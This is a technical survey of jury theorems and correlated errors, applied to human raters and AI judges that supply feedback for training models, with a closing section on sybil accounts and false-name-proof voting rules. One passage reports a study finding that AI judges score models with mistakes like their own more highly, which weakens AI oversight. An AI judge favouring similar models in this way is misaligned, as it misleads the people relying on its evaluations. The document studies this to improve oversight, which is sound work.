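$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

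For m independent voters, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 10 voters are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, 100 to 9.2, and 1,000 to 9.9. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case. The value of ρ for real raters has to be measured.

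The correlation that matters is between voters' errors. Pivato points out that voters who are always right always agree, but their errors aren't correlated because they make no errors. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't show that voters depend on one another.

The effective number also puts a limit on how often the majority can be wrong. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quantity strays far from its average, the probability of a wrong majority is at most

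$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}\,(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

For p = 0.7, this bound is 5.25 divided by the effective number of voters. Using it to guarantee 99% accuracy takes 525 effective voters, and no crowd has that many if ρ is above about 0.002. The bound is very conservative because it covers every possible pattern of correlation, and many patterns do far less harm than the worst case.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, and it can be a poor guide to the accuracy of a majority. In the nine-voter example, 10 of the 36 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other 26 have a correlation of 0, so the average correlation ρ is 0.28 and the effective number is 2.8. A majority of three independent voters would be right with probability 0.784, but the actual majority is right with probability only 0.70.

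The effective number can also understate how reliable a majority is. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems*, a later survey, that one answer is often easier to recognise than the other. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and jurors independently recognise guilt 90% of the time but innocence only 60% of the time. Across all trials their errors have a correlation of 0.12, so the effective number never exceeds 8.3. Yet a large jury will almost always be right, because about 90% of its members vote correctly when the defendant is guilty and about 60% when the defendant is innocent, and both are majorities.

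### The same correlation with different results

Even if we know every voter's accuracy and the correlation of every pair, we may not know how accurate the majority is. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, finds the best and worst cases for three voters who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every two:

| Outcome | Worst case | Best case |
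|---|---|---|
| All three right | 55% | 45% |
| Exactly two right | 15% | 45% |
| Exactly one right | 30% | 0% |
| None right | 0% | 10% |
| **Majority right** | **70%** | **90%** |

Both juries make the same number of errors on average. In the worst case, two voters often err together, which is just enough to outvote the third. In the best case, errors occur either singly, which leaves the majority right, or all three at once, when the third error makes no difference because two are enough to make the majority wrong. A majority of three independent voters would be right 84.4% of the time, so a positive correlation can even improve a majority's accuracy.

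To get a single answer, we have to assume something about how errors combine in groups of three or more voters. Kaniovski proves two theorems for voters of equal accuracy and equal pairwise correlation. The first assumes no correlations beyond those between pairs, in a sense defined by the statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur. Positive correlation then reduces the accuracy of a competent majority, to 78.8% in this example, and negative correlation increases it. The second uses the distribution closest to independence, measured by squared differences, among those with the required correlations. As long as this least-squares solution gives no outcome a negative probability, the correlation has no effect on majority accuracy.

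Enlarging a jury can make it less accurate under the first theorem's assumption. If each voter is right 55% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the majority is right 56.0% of the time with three voters and 55.6% with five.

Negative correlation between voters' errors can make a small group much more accurate. Suppose three voters take turns being wrong, so that exactly two are right about every question. Each is right two thirds of the time, and the majority is always right, whereas a majority of three independent voters of the same ability would be right 74% of the time. The average correlation in this example is −0.5, the lowest possible for three voters. For n voters the minimum is −1/(n − 1), because the variance of the share of correct votes can't be negative. This minimum approaches zero as n grows, so in a large crowd negative correlations are useful mainly for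 offsetting positive ones. Pivato suggests encouraging negative correlations by recruiting people who think differently and exposing them to opposing sources.

Correlation can also make majority voting less accurate than another rule. Suppose that four times out of five exactly two of three voters are right, and that otherwise all three are wrong. The majority is right 80% of the time. A rule that follows a split majority but picks the opposite of a unanimous verdict is always right. Under such a rule, an extra vote for an answer can make it lose. Pivato cites Shapley and Grofman's 1984 finding that rules of this kind are sometimes more reliable than majority voting. Using one would be hard to justify without very good evidence about how the voters go wrong.

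### When large crowds still become infallible

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still be more accurate than a single voter, and approach certainty as the group grows, if the average correlation is positive but below a certain limit. Kaniovski notes that this limit becomes stricter as the group grows. A majority becomes almost certain to be right in a large enough group if the average covariance shrinks towards zero as the group grows and the voters' average accuracy stays clearly above one half.

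Pivato extends this long-run result to every rule whose outcome depends only on the average of the votes, once we write each vote as a list of numbers. These include plurality, the Borda count, the Kemeny rule and the practice of averaging numerical estimates. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each voter's expected vote points to the correct answer, by a safe margin when the possible answers are separate.
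- The average variance of a vote grows more slowly than the number of voters.
- The average covariance between two voters' errors approaches zero.

A large crowd will then almost certainly choose the correct answer, or come very close to it if the answer is a number.

The last condition allows strong correlations between friends. Suppose each of a million voters has 150 friends, friends' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and strangers' errors are uncorrelated. The effective number of voters is about 13,000. If the errors of every pair of voters instead had a correlation of only 0.1, it would be about 10. A weak influence on everybody can do much more harm than strong influences within small circles. Pivato proves that local correlations become harmless as the population grows, if the average number of friends grows more slowly than the population. In a standard model where people repeatedly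 average their opinions with those of others, discussion is also harmless if nobody has too much influence.

A vanishing average covariance is sufficient but not necessary. If 51% of voters are always right and the other 49% all follow the same coin toss, the average covariance stays positive however large the crowd gets, but the majority is always right. Peleg and Zamir use mixtures of this kind to construct many correlated crowds that satisfy the theorem.

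They also prove that too much correlation rules out infallibility. If the majority is almost always right, the share of correct votes almost always lies between one half and 1. When the average share is p, its variance is then largest if it takes only those two extreme values, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) \le \bigl(p - \tfrac12\bigr)(1-p)$$

in the limit. For voters who are all right 70% of the time, the bound is 0.06, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.29. A crowd whose correlation stays above that level can't become infallible, and one below it may or may not.

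Voters are exchangeable if swapping them changes none of the probabilities. By de Finetti's theorem, an unlimited supply of exchangeable voters behaves as if a number α were first drawn at random and each voter were then right with probability α, independently of the others. We can think of α as the quality of the information available to everyone. Peleg and Zamir prove that the probability of a correct majority approaches one as the number of these voters grows if and only if α is certain to be above one half.

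In 1993, Ladha used de Finetti's theorem to show that a majority of exchangeable voters is more reliable than a single voter under any of three conditions: α is always above one half, α has a symmetric distribution with one peak and a mean above one half, or α has a beta distribution with a mean above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, as a small correction, that the majority can't do better than a single voter who is never wrong.

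Sven Berg and Ladha also studied voters who influence those after them. An urn with seven white balls and three black ones illustrates this influence. Each voter draws a ball, votes correctly if it is white, and puts it back with another of the same colour. Every voter is right 70% of the time overall, but early errors make later ones more likely. The correlation between any two votes is 1/11, and the majority's accuracy approaches 91% instead of 100% as the group grows. Pivato reports that Berg and Ladha found such groups are still more reliable than individuals, but large ones don't become infallible. If voters instead keep the balls they draw, each correct vote makes the next one slightly less likely, and Condorcet's long-run conclusion holds.

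### A limit set by shared evidence

Jurors in a trial all see the same witnesses and documents, and their votes depend on the truth only through this evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as the jury grows, the accuracy of the majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however large the jury is.

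For example, suppose the evidence supports the correct answer 90% of the time, and each juror independently has an 80% chance of voting for the answer the evidence supports. A single juror is right 74% of the time, either by following good evidence (0.9 × 0.8) or by misreading bad evidence (0.1 × 0.2). A majority of five jurors is right 85% of the time, and a very large jury approaches 90%. If voters with the same individual accuracy were fully independent, a jury of seven would pass 90%.

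The majority in a large jury is about 80% whether the evidence is good or misleading, so its size doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. If the evidence misled the first jury, a second jury that hears it will almost always make the same mistake. Adding jurors reduces errors from misreading the evidence, but only different evidence can correct errors from misleading evidence.

Dietrich and List apply their result to criminal law. Suppose guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, evidence pointing to either one misleads one time in ten, and a conviction requires 95% certainty. Even a unanimous verdict from a million jurors would not meet that standard.

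### Independence or competence

Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2012 paper extends this argument to everything that affects several voters at once. They imagine a government in late 2007 asking economists whether a recession is coming. The economists don't talk to one another, but they read the same bank reports and make the same theoretical assumptions. Even weather that gives everyone a headache could make their errors correlated.

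If we hold all these common causes fixed, the economists' remaining errors may well be independent. One might misread a table, for instance, and another might be distracted by a quarrel at home. But the competence premise is then implausible. If the reports hide the banks' losses, most competent economists will be wrong. In the jury example, each juror's accuracy is 80% when the evidence is good but only 20% when it is misleading.

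Their survey sets out the dilemma as follows:

| Held fixed | Errors are independent | Voters are right more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

We can't avoid the problem by taking independence from the bottom row and competence from the top row. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with each voter right 99% of the time, and half are hard, with each voter right 49% of the time. Voters are right 74% of the time overall, and their errors are independent once we know the type of question. On easy questions, even a small group is almost always right. On hard ones, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to reach the wrong answer, because each voter is wrong slightly more often than right. The majority's overall accuracy falls to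 about 71% with 101 voters and 63% with 1,001, and it approaches 50% as the group grows.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore propose a different competence premise. For any distance from one half, questions on which voters' accuracy is that far above it must be at least as common as questions on which it is equally far below. In one of their examples, the accuracy of every voter varies between questions like this:

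| Accuracy on the question | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Under this premise, larger groups are usually more reliable than smaller ones, and never less. But as a group grows, its accuracy approaches only the share of questions on which voters are right more often than not, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time. Here that limit is 65%, compared with 57% for a single voter.

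This seems a better description of real groups than Condorcet's version, although the premise can be hard to check. A group may face many questions on which everyone is slightly misled and few on which everyone is slightly better than chance, as in the example with easy and hard questions. Checking whether this is so requires knowing the answers to a good sample of the group's past questions.

The revised theorem also changes the case for letting voters talk. Discussion can break the independence that Condorcet's version assumes, and in that version individual accuracy hardly matters in a large group as long as it exceeds one half. The revised theorem treats discussion as one of the common causes, which helps if it turns hard questions into easy ones. If one economist finds the hidden losses and tells the rest, their votes become more correlated and more accurate.

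### Copying someone who knows more

The revised theorem still doesn't cover people who simply copy another person's vote. Boland and colleagues studied this in 1989 with an opinion leader whom each of the other voters follows with probability f, independently of one another. Those who don't follow the leader use their own judgement, which is right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by not following, so the share of correct votes in a large crowd is about (1 − f)p. The majority can outvote the leader if this is above one half, which means

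$$f < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

For p = 0.7, the limit is about 29%. As the crowd grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if copying is below this limit, and the leader's accuracy if copying is above it.

That may still be an improvement, particularly in a small group. If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they all copy an expert who is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time, and it would take 17 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time to do better. According to Pivato, David Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders can improve majority decisions under certain conditions.

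Merging copied votes can therefore make a decision worse. In the nine-voter example, suppose the five who vote alike are copying someone who is right 90% of the time, while the other four are still right 70% of the time. If all nine votes count, the majority is right 90% of the time. Counting the five as one vote reduces this to 89%, because any three of the four weaker voters can then outvote the expert. Counting them as three votes raises it to about 92%. The best weight for a bloc depends on how accurate its shared opinion is as well as on how many people hold it.

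## How many independent raters a pool contains

If raters' errors have an average correlation of 0.1, even a huge pool is worth no more than ten independent raters. To use this result, a developer has to estimate the correlation. How often raters agree is the most obvious statistic to use, but it is a poor guide to the correlation between their errors.

### Agreement and shared errors

Suppose two raters each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently. They agree on 82% of the questions, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Two other raters are each right 60% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They agree on 76% of the questions, with both right on 48% and both wrong on 28%. The more accurate pair agrees more often, even though only the less accurate pair has correlated errors.

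Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_{\text{obs}} - A_{\text{exp}}}{1 - A_{\text{exp}}}$$

The expected agreement is how often two people would agree if they answered at random but said "yes" as often as the real raters do. If "yes" is correct half the time, this is 50% for both pairs, and kappa is 0.64 for the accurate pair and 0.52 for the other. The independent raters still look more alike, because raters also agree when they both know the right answer.

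*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from error consistency, a measure that uses an answer key. This measure replaces the expected agreement with the agreement that independent raters of the same accuracy would reach, which is 82% for the first pair and 52% for the second. Error consistency is then 0 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, matching the correlations of their errors.

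When questions have several wrong answers, error consistency gives a perfect score to two models that are always wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. To fix this, Goel and colleagues developed a measure called CAPA, which compares the answers themselves and accounts for the probability a model assigns to each. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method. They count how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions both get wrong.

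Errors can also be correlated just because some questions are harder than others. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) checked for this by shuffling each AI judge's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of the correlation. A shared error does the same damage to an average whatever its cause, but the cause affects whether new raters would help. They help if the old ones all used the same faulty tool, but not if the question misleads everybody.

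### Prolific raters, shared tools and copied sources

A single prolific rater can dominate a dataset even if no two people judge the same question. Suppose one person supplies 600 of 1,000 comparisons and 400 others supply one each. Random slips average out over all 1,000, but the prolific rater's habits, such as a liking for long answers, affect 60% of the data. If sᵢ is rater i's share of the comparisons, the number of equally active people whose habits would average out as well is

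$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \frac{1}{0.6^2 + 400 \times 0.001^2} \approx 2.8$$

The developer can fix this by averaging each person's judgements first and then averaging across people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses this method in one analysis, and the result for each category changed by less than one point. But a casual rater's single hasty answer then has as much influence as all 600 of the prolific rater's judgements.

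Shared instructions and tools affect many raters. If raters follow guidelines that reward caution, they will agree about cautious answers, and this agreement is an error only if the guidelines are mistaken. AI tools are a greater concern. Suppose each rater copies the same chatbot's answer to a random third of the questions, and the chatbot is as accurate as the raters. Any two raters both copy it on an average of one question in nine, so their errors have a correlation of 1/9 and the pool can never be worth more than nine independent raters.

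*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text. It also cites a study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific said they had used one for open-ended questions. We can't calculate the correlation between raters from these figures, because people may use language models less when they only have to pick the better of two answers, and they may not all use the same model.

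*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a pre-registered experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations, some after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. Annotators often accepted them, which moved the distribution of labels towards the model's. Developers who show all their raters the same suggestions can therefore make the ratings dependent, even if the raters never communicate.

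Raters who copy a single source give the same answers, including the same mistakes. Identical mistakes are much better evidence of copying than identical correct answers, especially if there were many ways to be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models.

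### The best weights for correlated raters

Suppose several raters estimate the same quantity, such as an answer's quality on a ten-point scale, and none of them is too high or too low on average. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of their errors and **1** for a vector of ones. A weighted average with weights w has variance wᵀΣw, and among all weights that add up to 1, the variance is smallest for

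$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

With these weights, every rater's error has the same covariance with the error of the average. If one rater's covariance were higher, moving a little weight from that rater to another would reduce the variance.

For example, suppose raters A, B and C each have an error variance of 1. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and C's errors are independent of both. A and B have the same weight, a, by symmetry, and C has weight c. The covariance between a rater's error and the weighted average's error is a + 0.8a for A and c for C. Setting these equal gives c = 1.8a, and since the weights add up to 1, a is about 0.26 and c about 0.47.

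| Method | Weights of A, B and C | Variance of the average | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.511 | 1.96 |
| A and B share one vote | 0.250, 0.250, 0.500 | 0.475 | 2.11 |
| Best weights | 0.263, 0.263, 0.474 | 0.474 | 2.11 |

The best weights improve only slightly on equal ones, and treating A and B as one rater does almost as well. If the three raters are voting yes or no, the best weights always give the same result as majority rule, because any two raters have more than half of the total weight.

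### Raters with negative weights

Equally accurate raters can have very different weights, but unequal accuracy can make a weight negative even when there are only two raters. If σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of their errors and ρ is the correlation, B's weight is negative whenever

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_B}$$

Suppose the errors of raters A and B have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8. When A scores an answer one point too high, B scores it 1.6 points too high on average, so a score from B well above A's suggests that A's is also too high. The best weights are 1.33 for A and −0.33 for B. If A gives an answer 6 and B gives it 9, the best estimate is 5. The variance of this estimate is 0.8, compared with 1 for A alone.

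With yes-or-no votes, a negative weight requires at least three raters. Suppose A and B are each wrong on a different 10% of the questions, and C makes every mistake that either of them makes. Two of the three raters are then wrong on 20% of the questions, so a majority vote is right only 80% of the time. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, A + B − C, which gives C a negative weight, is always correct.

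Giving a rater a negative weight can be reasonable when combining instruments or AI judges whose errors the developer knows well. But it would be very hard to justify to a person whose rating also expressed a preference, because giving an answer a higher score would lower its final score. The developer can instead require every weight to be at least zero. In the numerical example, B then gets no weight, and the variance rises from 0.8 to 1.

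### Estimating correlations from too few questions

In practice, the covariances have to be estimated from questions with known answers. A pool of 32 raters has 496 pairs, and two human raters may have judged only a few of the same questions.

Inverting the matrix magnifies small errors in these estimates, especially for very similar raters. Suppose two raters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Each should then get a weight of 0.5. On a 50-question test, chance will typically make one rater's errors look about 6% more spread out than the other's. That difference changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, and a 12% difference makes one of them negative.

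Errors in estimating the weights do more damage in larger pools. If 32 raters are interchangeable, equal weights are best. With normally distributed errors, an average using weights estimated from 50 test questions would have about 2.7 times the variance of the equally weighted average. With 1,000 questions, its variance would be only about 3% higher than with equal weights. When test questions are scarce, sorting raters into a few groups based on known connections and estimating one correlation for each group is safer.

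Kohli tried weights from the inverse correlation matrix on a panel of nine AI judges. The panel's accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.1% on one dataset and by less than a point on two others, but fell from 88.7% to 86.2% on the fourth. Kohli suspects overfitting. But with nine judges and about 800 questions to estimate the weights from, chance errors in the correlations should have been fairly small. Another possible reason is that the weights minimise the variance of an average, which isn't the same as making a vote correct as often as possible.

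### Dawid–Skene and its extensions

Developers often have no answer key. A method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 estimates the answers and the raters' accuracies together. It assumes that every question has one true answer, that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each response to each true answer, and that raters err independently once we know the truth. The calculation runs as follows:

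1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their responses with the current guesses.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

If there are two possible answers and a rater is right with probability p whichever answer is correct, the rater's vote has weight log(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time.

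The method estimates accuracy from agreement, so raters who copy one another can distort its estimates. Suppose three of five raters copy a source that is right 60% of the time, and the other two are independent and right 80% of the time. The three copiers always form the majority, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. Each of the better raters agrees with the source only 56% of the time, so the method estimates their accuracy at 56%, and further rounds don't correct these errors.

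One extension adds a hidden answer for each group of raters, such as workers from one organisation. The group's answer depends on the truth, and its members' responses depend only on the group's answer. In the example, this reduces the five raters' responses to three independent answers, whose accuracies can be calculated from how often they agree. The source agrees with each of the other two 56% of the time, and those two agree with each other 68% of the time. If both answers are equally common and raters are equally accurate on each, doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.12, 0.12 and 0.36. Each result is the product of the two raters' values of 2p − 1, where p is a rater's accuracy. The source's value is therefore √(0.12 × 0.12/0.36), or 0.2, so it is right 60% of the time.

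Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, argue that AI judges rarely fall into such neat groups, because their training data, designs and prompts overlap in many ways. Their own model allows a separate link between every two judges. If vⱼ is judge j's vote, 0 or 1, and y is the true answer, then

$$P(v \mid y) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} v_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} v_j v_k\Bigr)$$

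where h measures each judge's tendency to vote 1, and W is positive for two judges who tend to vote 1 together. If every W is zero, this is the two-answer version of Dawid–Skene. If the links are the same whatever the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote.

If the correlations between raters depend on the true answer, the pattern of agreement is evidence about that answer. Suppose each judge flags half of the toxic comments and half of the harmless ones. Nearly all the judges vote the same way on any toxic comment, whether they flag it or not, but they split evenly on harmless ones. No weighting of the votes can help identify the toxic comments, but a rule that labels a comment toxic when nearly all the judges agree will be right almost every time if there are enough judges.

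Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the methods with six AI judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct. The methods had no answer key.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Same links for both answers | Links depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
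| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Kohli is more pessimistic, because Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the nine judges' actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli expects methods that model the dependence to face the same limit, but didn't test them. The gains in the table suggest these methods can do better, at least on some tasks. *CARE* (2026) takes a related approach and models hidden influences, such as an answer's length or style, that may sway several judges in the same direction.

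### How independent are AI judges?

Kim and colleagues studied 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Random errors would have matched 33% of the time on HELM and 13% on Hugging Face. Some of the excess may come from the questions, since unrelated models can make the same mistake when a wrong answer is especially plausible. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

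Goel and colleagues also report that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A second judge that makes similar mistakes would be unlikely to correct this bias.

Several studies from 2026 estimate how many independent votes a panel contains. Kohli had nine models from seven families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, using three datasets with 100 human labels per item. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 newer models on the same datasets. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had seven models check product information, each with three prompts. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in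 *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked one model the same question several times. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) also used repeated answers from one model, which had to predict which version of something would do better in a real trial.

| Study | Panel | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One Qwen3 model, any number of votes | At most 1.06 |
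| Yang and colleagues | One MiniMax model, any number of votes | At most 1.5 |
| *The Judge Knows When It Knows* | One model, 16 votes | 1.9–2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 2.2–2.5 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 7 models with 3 prompts each | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models from 10 companies | 2.0–2.2 |

The limits for Yang and colleagues follow from the correlations they measured, 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. The figures from *The Judge Knows When It Knows* use correlations between votes instead of errors, which would normally exaggerate dependence. But its judges agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the real results, so shared accuracy can't explain much of their agreement.

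The 32 judges provided slightly fewer effective votes than Kohli's nine did, because their errors were more correlated. This fits the trend towards more similar mistakes, but the larger panel also included up to five models from one company.

When a pool has a low effective number of independent raters, unanimity is much weaker evidence that they are right. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed about an item in the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on these datasets are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison between people and the judges favours people, because a label counts as wrong if it differs from the most common human label.

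If people legitimately disagree about an item, a panel may need to reproduce the spread of their opinions as well as the most common one. Li and colleagues therefore measured how closely the 32 judges matched the distribution of the 100 human labels. The judges matched it as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset.

### Does mixing model families help?

Mixing model families helps most when the alternative is to use one model several times. Scarinci and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. No human checked most of the reference labels, because the panel had agreed with the original labels, so both accuracy figures may be too high.

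Choosing models from different families or companies helps much less if the panel already contains different models. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges in the same family and 0.39 between judges in different families, and the three most closely correlated pairs were all from different families. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, while the average panel of seven had 2.09. Li and colleagues compared random panels of nine with panels that had at most one model per company. Limiting each company to one model did not increase their measure of diversity on one dataset and increased it by about 2% on the other two.

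Mixing models does not always improve on using a single model. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, panels with eight votes from each of two models did about as well as panels with all 16 votes from one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used one model to audit the evidence that other models had selected on 300 claims. Replacing the auditor with a model from another family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a separate judge's verdicts. Asking that judge five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, raised its number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196.

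Choosing models for their diversity also risks choosing worse models. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found that one common measure of diversity was almost the same thing as low average accuracy. Combinations of three models beat their own best member less than 10% of the time on each of three benchmarks.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only panels that were more accurate than the five or seven best individual judges combined. Replacing two of those top judges made the panel 25% to 56% more diverse on their measure and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower but made different mistakes. Because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same questions, the gains would probably be smaller on new questions.

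## One person behind many accounts

A developer who knows that several accounts belong to one person can count them as one rater. But the owner of sybil accounts has a reason to hide the connection, unlike a rater who happens to use the same chatbot as everyone else. The developer can try to detect the hidden accounts, or choose a voting rule under which extra accounts don't benefit their owner.

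### Rules that make extra accounts useless

Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, call a rule false-name-proof if nobody ever benefits from using more than one identity. Conitzer and colleagues note that the property matters for an online vote but not for a faculty meeting where people vote by raising their hands.

Makoto Yokoo and others first developed the idea for auctions, where the requirement is strict but can be met. For instance, a seller can offer all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Extra bids from the same person can only raise the price that person pays. The method may give items to someone who has no use for them, but the winner still depends on the bids.

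Votes carry no such price, and the requirement rules out almost every voting rule. Suppose people choose between x and y, accounts are free, and the rule may use chance. Write P(a, b) for the probability that x wins with a votes for x and b for y. Once a supporter of x has voted, their second vote must not raise P, or they would gain by casting it. If we also require that a vote for x never lowers x's chances, then P(1, b), P(2, b), P(3, b) and so on must all be equal. The same goes for votes for y. P is therefore the same whenever each option has at least one vote, and it is one half if the rule treats the options alike.

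Under the unanimity rule, the votes decide between two options only if they are unanimous. Any split, whether 60 to 40 or 100 to 1, leads to a coin toss. With more than two options, according to Conitzer and Yokoo, the best rule in a certain sense is to pick two at random, ignoring the votes, and apply the unanimity rule to them.

Rules that favour some options can avoid the coin toss, but they give a single account a lot of power. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) cites a result about groups that choose a set of objects and whose members' preferences are restricted. If the rule is false-name-proof, gives nobody a reason to vote insincerely and makes every set a possible outcome, then each object needs either one vote or everybody's vote to be chosen. One person can therefore force some objects through and block the others.

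### When each account costs something

These results assume that extra accounts cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose instead that each extra vote costs c, measured as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. If x has a votes, y has b, and a ≥ b > 0, the most responsive false-name-proof rule that treats the options alike elects x with probability

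$$P(a,b) = \min\bigl\{1,\ \tfrac12 + c\,(a-b)\bigr\}$$

With c at 0.01 and a vote of 60 to 40, x wins 70% of the time. If one of y's supporters adds 21 accounts, y's chance of winning rises from 30% to 51%. The increase is worth 0.21 to that supporter, but the accounts cost 0.21, so the supporter makes no profit.

The drawback is that an option with an honest lead of 20 votes still loses 30% of the time. This matters less in large electorates, because the rule uses chance only when the lead is below 1/(2c), which is 50 votes here. With 600 votes to 400, x is certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the rule almost always chooses the majority's option once the electorate is large enough.

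Unfortunately, y's 40 supporters can split the cost of the 21 accounts, so that each spends about 0.005 for the same gain of 0.21. The best rule that withstands cost-sharing elects x with probability ½ + c(1/40 + 1/41 + … + 1/59), which is about 50.4%. The sum is close to ln(60/40), so x's probability exceeds ½ by roughly c times the Bradley–Terry gap, and a larger electorate with the same split doesn't increase this advantage.

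The value of c also depends on the stakes. Opening another email account may be too much trouble for someone voting on a favourite video, but the expense would be negligible for a company whose sales depend on a ranking.

### Twenty-one accounts or twenty-one people

Suppose 100 people each compare two chatbot answers, x and y, and 60 prefer x. The Bradley–Terry gap in x's favour is ln(60/40), or 0.41. Then one of the 40 who prefer y opens 21 more accounts and votes for y from each. Now y leads 61 to 60 and the gap falls to −0.02, so a reward model fitted to these votes would score y slightly higher.

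If the developer suspects the 21 accounts are connected, they could compromise by counting them as the square root of their number, about 4.6 votes. Then y has 44.6 votes and x leads again, by 0.30. The cheat would now need 401 accounts, because the square root has to exceed 20. But if the cheat can make the accounts look like 11 unrelated groups of four, each group counts as two votes and 44 accounts are enough.

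Now suppose that the 21 accounts belong to 21 different people who sincerely prefer y. Then y has a majority of 61 voters to 60, but the square-root discount would make the minority's choice win.

The comparison data are identical in the two cases, so any rule that uses only the votes must give the same result in both. Choosing x overrules a real majority in the second case, while choosing y lets one person overrule 60 out of 100 people in the first. The rule also cannot identify which 21 of the 61 votes for y to discount, and taking the square root of each side's total would leave y ahead.

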